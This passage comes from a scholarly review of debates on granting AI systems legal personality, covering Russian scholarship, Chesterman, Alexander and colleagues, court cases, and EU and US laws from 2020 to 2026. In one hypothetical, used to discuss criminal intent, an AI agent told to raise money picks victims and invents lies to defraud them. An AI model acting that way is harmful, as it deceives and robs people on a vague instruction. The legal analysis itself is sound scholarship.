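Suppliers already accept orders placed by software, but they do so because the hospital pays. A better test of social recognition is whether they would ship goods on the agent's own credit. Some might, if a public register showed the size of the fund. They could do this without liking the agent or thinking of it as an equal, so it could have social recognition in the easier sense but not in the criteria paper's sense.

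Suppose the agent then orders 40,000 boxes of gloves at €5 each when the hospital needs only 4,000. The bill is €200,000. If the hospital is the buyer, it owes the money. If the agent is the buyer, the supplier can collect €50,000 from the fund and loses the other €150,000, which should count as harm to an existing legal person under the second question. As remedies, Wojtczak suggests that those who profit from an AI system could finance it, that insurance could be compulsory and priced by how often the system fails, or that those who must maintain the system could be liable. The agent might pass if it had enough insurance.

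The agent does worst on the question about benefit. Wojtczak argues that legal status would help victims, who could claim from the AI system instead of pursuing its producer, user, trainer and data provider. That could be an advantage after an accident, but the glove supplier already has a single debtor, the hospital. A hospital that wants to limit its risk can set up a subsidiary and have the software place the subsidiary's orders, under rules that suppliers' lawyers already know. A supplier in Utah would have another reason to prefer the subsidiary, because courts there may not recognize the agent as a legal person.

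## Citations, later work and the law from 2020 to 2026

In 2020 Dremliuga turned from whether an AI system could be held responsible for its own acts to which human should be held responsible for them. Dremliuga and Prisekina (2020) treat AI as a tool of crime in *The Concept of Culpability in Criminal Law and AI Systems*. They think the existing rules for establishing culpability, the intent or negligence that makes someone guilty of an offense, do not work when the tool is an AI system.

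Courts usually infer intent from what the accused did. Dremliuga and Prisekina argue that courts cannot rely on this when the accused used an AI system, because the system has, in some sense, a designed will of its own. If someone tells an AI agent to raise money quickly, and the agent chooses the victims and makes up the lies, a court can infer little from the instruction alone about whether that person wanted to defraud anyone.

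On negligence, they focus on the developer, who can foresee some of the harm and act on it. They expect very bad results for society if developers are never criminally liable for their products, and bad results too if developers have to allow for every possible harm, so they call for a balance.

All this assumes a human defendant. It roughly matches two of Hallevy's models, perpetration via another and natural and probable consequence, and leaves out his model of direct liability for the machine. That is consistent with the pros-and-cons paper, since a state that *may* recognize AI as a legal person but has not done so still needs someone to prosecute.

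Dremliuga (2022), in *Regulatory Principles of Development, Introduction and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI policy in China, Singapore, South Korea and Japan, and did not return to legal personality. He defines an AI system as software that imitates some aspect of intelligent behavior and depends less than other software on the will of its developer or user. He concludes that responsibility should lie with developers, owners and others who operate AI, although a supporter of electronic persons could start from the same definition.

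Two points in the 2022 paper still bear on the criteria. Dremliuga finds that the four countries put the prosperity of society first, and he thinks this approach suits Russia better than the Western one. The 2019 question about benefit to the state and society reflects the same priority. He also contrasts a Western belief that machines cannot be completely independent with East Asian traditions of harmony between people and the things around them. If he is right, AI might gain social recognition sooner in Japan than in Germany, but he does not draw that conclusion.

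### Militsyna's "truncated" personality

The 2019 papers have received modest attention, and scholars have read the criteria paper more carefully. Wojtczak and Militsyna both discuss its arguments in detail and disagree with parts of it. Militsyna also makes her own proposal for lawmakers to use if they decide they want electronic persons.

Militsyna calls it a "truncated" legal personality. It would cover some civil-law relations, such as commerce, but not criminal or family law, so an AI system could not marry. Its extent would depend on the system's capabilities and purpose. Militsyna would also prohibit certain dangerous lines of development by law and require every system to carry a "black box" that records what went wrong, as aircraft do.

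Systems that the law classed as dangerous would also have to be insured and registered, either nationally or in an international register. The owner would pay regular contributions into a reserve fund until it reached an amount set by law. The fund would cover losses that the insurance did not, and the owner would top it up after each payout. If the owner sold the system, the fund would pass to the buyer.

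These precautions are sensible, but legal personality seems to add nothing to them. The owner insures the system, pays into the fund and can sell both, much as car owners insure and sell their cars without the cars being legal persons.

Legal personality would make a difference only when a robot's insurance and fund could not cover the damage. Suppose a delivery robot causes €1 million of damage, its insurance pays €700,000 and its fund holds €200,000. Militsyna does not say whether the victim can claim the remaining €100,000 from the owner. If the victim can, the robot's personality has changed nothing for either of them. If not, it has shifted that loss from the owner to the victim, the danger Bryson, Diamantis and Grant described.

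Militsyna limited her proposal to the AI of her time, which she considered narrow, meaning that each system could do only the kind of task it was built for. To recognize general AI, she favored a test by Anatolii Starostin, in which a person teaches a machine an unfamiliar game in conversation and the machine then plays it, though it need not win. Chatbots can now do this, so by her own test lawmakers would have to revisit the proposal. She had said that new capabilities might change her answer. Her example of an outright prohibition was a ban on connecting a system on the verge of general AI to the global network before careful testing.

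### A citation that does not match its source

The pros-and-cons paper has fared worse. *Concepts of Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence* (Sultonova, Vasyukov and Kirillova, 2023) cites "Dremliuga et al., 2019" twice, first among works that identify the ability to interact with physical reality as a ground for giving AI a special legal personality, and again for the claim that such a personality would settle who authored works created entirely by AI.

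Their list of references shows that they mean the pros-and-cons paper, in which Dremliuga and colleagues neither discuss who is the author of works made by AI nor treat interaction with the physical world as a ground for personality. The first citation comes close to reversing the position of Dremliuga and colleagues, who deny that there is any list of qualities that makes something a subject of law. The same table has similar problems with other entries, including Solaiman, who concluded that robots cannot be legal persons, and Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, who advised against making them legal persons.

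Sultonova and colleagues began with more than 140 papers from the citation databases Scopus and Web of Science and kept 41 works, mostly from 2017 to 2023. They report that 38% of the researchers liken AI to a juridical person, 32% favor a new status of electronic person, 23% treat AI as an object of law and 7% liken it to a human being. On these figures, 77% support legal personality in some form.

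The count is weak evidence of scholarly opinion. No whole number of works out of 41 comes to 38% or 23%, so the percentages must have some other basis, which the three do not explain. As an example of a source for the view that AI is an object of law, they cite an article on machine learning in drug discovery. Even an accurate count would show only the views of people who write about AI personality, and lawyers who consider the idea a waste of time seldom do.

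Sultonova and colleagues themselves propose a "conditionally special" legal personality for systems with certain abilities, including learning, creative work and adapting to change. They say one aim of this status should be to "remove responsibility from individuals" when AI causes harm. Most other writers on the subject regard that as the main outcome to avoid.

They are more useful on Sophia, the robot that Saudi Arabia made a citizen. They report that critics objected to the robot getting citizenship quickly while millions of migrants who live and work in the country cannot get it, and pointed out that Sophia did not follow the dress rules for Saudi women. They also believe the affair split society, but give no opinion data. If they are right, a government that recognizes an AI system before the public is ready can make social recognition harder to win, particularly where people are still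 waiting for the same rights.

### Will and interest in Russian scholarship

Some Russian writers still look to the features of the machine itself to decide whether it should be a legal person. Yapryntsev, Khmelevskoi and Kalashnikov (2025), in *AI through the Prism of Its Legal Personality*, propose starting from four features: AI is a complex system, it learns from data, it can reason and make decisions, and it adapts. They sort such features into "volitional" ones, such as autonomy, and "functional" ones. As a test for legal personality, the four features would cover a lot of software, since a streaming service's film recommender arguably has all of them. They also report an opposing Russian view, from Kibalnik and Volosyuk in 2018, that lawyers should drop the idea of a machine's "will" because it is metaphysical, while decisions on legal capacity mainly concern the public interest. This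 view is close to the criteria paper's approach.

The Moscow lawyer Gennady Uvarkin (2026), in *Автономия лица и автономность систем искусственного интеллекта* ("The autonomy of a person and the autonomy of AI systems"), argues firmly against recognizing AI as a legal person. He thinks the debate confuses two meanings of autonomy. An AI system is autonomous in that it can carry out a task without someone directing each step, while a person has autonomy of will, the ability to form intentions and choose goals. His examples are deciding where to go on holiday and what to cook for dinner, questions that have many acceptable answers and that people ask only because they want something.

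Uvarkin argues that no amount of problem-solving ability can make a system a subject of law. He cites Valery Zorkin, the president of Russia's Constitutional Court, who said in 2024 that legal doctrine has always linked the subject of law with will and interest, and that AI cannot be a subject of law without them. He also cites the jurist Sergei Sarbash, who held that robots with free will and interests of their own would be a new subject of civil law. Uvarkin's position is a form of the missing-something argument, with will and interest as the missing qualities.

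Uvarkin adds that AI cannot produce anything that does not follow from its training, and doubts that it could start a new movement in art. The first claim looks doubtful now that AI systems have found original mathematical proofs, but his argument does not depend on it, because a system could prove a theorem that no one else had managed to prove without wanting to prove it.

The argument fits infants and companies less well. A newborn cannot form intentions or choose goals in Uvarkin's sense, and a company does so only through its directors, yet both are legal persons. Uvarkin sees the problem with companies and asks whether they set a precedent for AI or are a special case because there are people behind them. The second answer would exclude an AI system that ran itself, but not one with the human proxy that the criteria paper proposes.

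Uvarkin also writes that in any legal system personality is connected more with social aims and public values than with technical complexity. Here Uvarkin concedes a good deal to Dremliuga. If personality depends on social aims, autonomy of will is only one reason a society might have for recognizing someone as a legal person, although for human beings it is a very good one.

### "Could", "must" and "should"

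Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, comes closest to the conclusion of the pros-and-cons paper. In *From Slaves to Synths?* he writes that most legal systems could give AI legal personality, that none has to, and that none should for now. The first two points match what Dremliuga and colleagues said in 2019. With the third, he answers a question they left open, whether a state that is free to recognize AI would be wise to do so.

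Chesterman examines two possible reasons for recognition, usefulness and moral worth, and finds neither sufficient yet. On usefulness, he argues that the comparison with companies fails because people can ultimately trace a company's decisions to human beings, whereas an AI system may be opaque even to its makers. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell the victim to sue the car, which owns nothing. Business does not need the change either, because American law already accepts contracts made by "electronic agents" under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and attributes them to whoever uses the software.

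On moral worth, Chesterman says that no AI system has yet shown evidence of consciousness and that people who feel sympathy for a talking machine are projecting, but he leaves the matter open for the future. This position is weaker than his position on usefulness, which rests on how liability works, because it depends on what would count as evidence of consciousness, and he admits that we do not understand consciousness even in ourselves.

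One of Chesterman's options for lawmakers, "functional recognition", would let a system act for human beings in limited areas such as trading or logistics, but never in its own name. A person would always be ultimately liable. This option separates the roles of legal person and agent, which the criteria paper did not clearly distinguish.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, pose a more basic challenge, because they deny that there is a single status to grant or withhold. They distinguish two kinds of legal person:

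- **Fictional persons**, such as companies, exist because the law creates them. The law can limit their rights or dissolve them when policy requires.
- **Non-fictional persons**, such as human beings, exist whether or not the law notices them. The law recognizes them by giving them a legal identity, and this brings rights that a state may not take away, including the right to life and freedom from slavery.

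They hold that nothing can be both a fictional and a non-fictional person, and that a fictional person cannot become a non-fictional one. On this view, a legislature that gave an AI system the status of a company would not be taking a first step toward giving it human rights.

Under this distinction, Dremliuga and colleagues are talking about fictional personality when they say in 2019 that a state may recognize AI as it recognizes companies. Their question of whether people have a moral duty to recognize AI makes most sense for non-fictional personality. So "may" and "need not" answer different questions, and a system could one day deserve legal identity even if making it a company would be useless.

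It also weakens the precedents. Alexander and colleagues argue that when a legislature makes a river a legal person, the person is strictly an organization of human beings with rights and duties concerning the river, and they say the same of idols. If so, the atypical legal persons in the criteria paper show that a state can create an organization around an AI system, which nobody disputes. The criterion of benefit fits a decision to create such an organization well. For a non-fictional person, Alexander and colleagues say that the question is what it deserves, and that the convenience of others does not settle it.

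The division is probably less clean than Alexander and colleagues make it. They state that the law everywhere treats animals as objects, but an Argentine court recognized the chimpanzee Cecilia as a legal person, though she was neither a human being nor an organization. Kurki's account, which holds that personality comes in parts, would also allow mixtures. Alexander and colleagues reply that mixtures make the law contradict itself. Their worst example is slavery, in which the law treated slaves as persons for some purposes and as property for others.

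Their positive argument also rests on this worry about contradiction, and it does not depend on whether AI can suffer. They accept that today's systems should remain objects, because treating them as persons would disrupt the law more than it would help. But they expect trouble if future robots become very similar to humans and people want to marry them, leave them money or set them free. The law allows none of this with an object, so they tentatively conclude that giving legal identity to a small class of such robots might keep the law most consistent.

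However, a legislature could refuse. People love their dogs, and some would like to leave them money, but the law stays consistent by not letting dogs inherit. Human-like robots would strain the law only if judges and the public came to feel that the refusal was wrong, which would bring back the moral question that Alexander and colleagues set aside.

### Courts and legislatures

Alexander and colleagues found in 2025 that every legal system that had ruled on whether AI is a person classed it as an object, and that courts looked for a human being or a company to hold responsible. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida case about a self-driving system, the jury divided the blame between the driver and the company. In *Garcia v. Character AI*, also in Florida, the plaintiff blamed the company for harm done by its chatbot's words, while the company's motion to dismiss implied that the user was responsible.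 Neither side could blame the chatbot, because the law does not recognize it as a speaker.

Russia takes the same view. In *К вопросу о возможности генеративных технологий выступать субъектом преступления* ("On whether generative technologies can be the perpetrator of a crime"), Danil Budko (2025) writes that AI cannot have rights or duties under Russian law. This is modest evidence, because the source is a short conference abstract by a doctoral student at the Interior Ministry's management academy, but it agrees with what Zorkin said the year before.

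The European Union has in practice dropped the idea of electronic persons and treats AI largely as a product. Its 2024 product liability directive counts software as a product, so someone harmed by a defective AI system can claim compensation from the manufacturer. The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Victims whose claims fall outside product liability must therefore rely on national law, which leaves some of the liability gap that worried the European Parliament in 2017.

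Utah and Idaho have gone further by forbidding recognition of AI as a legal person. Utah's ban, a 2024 bill called the Legal Personhood Amendments, exemplifies what Chesterman calls affirming human exclusivity. These bans are consistent with the 2019 argument, because a legislature would not need to forbid recognition if it were legally impossible, and a later legislature can repeal the ban.
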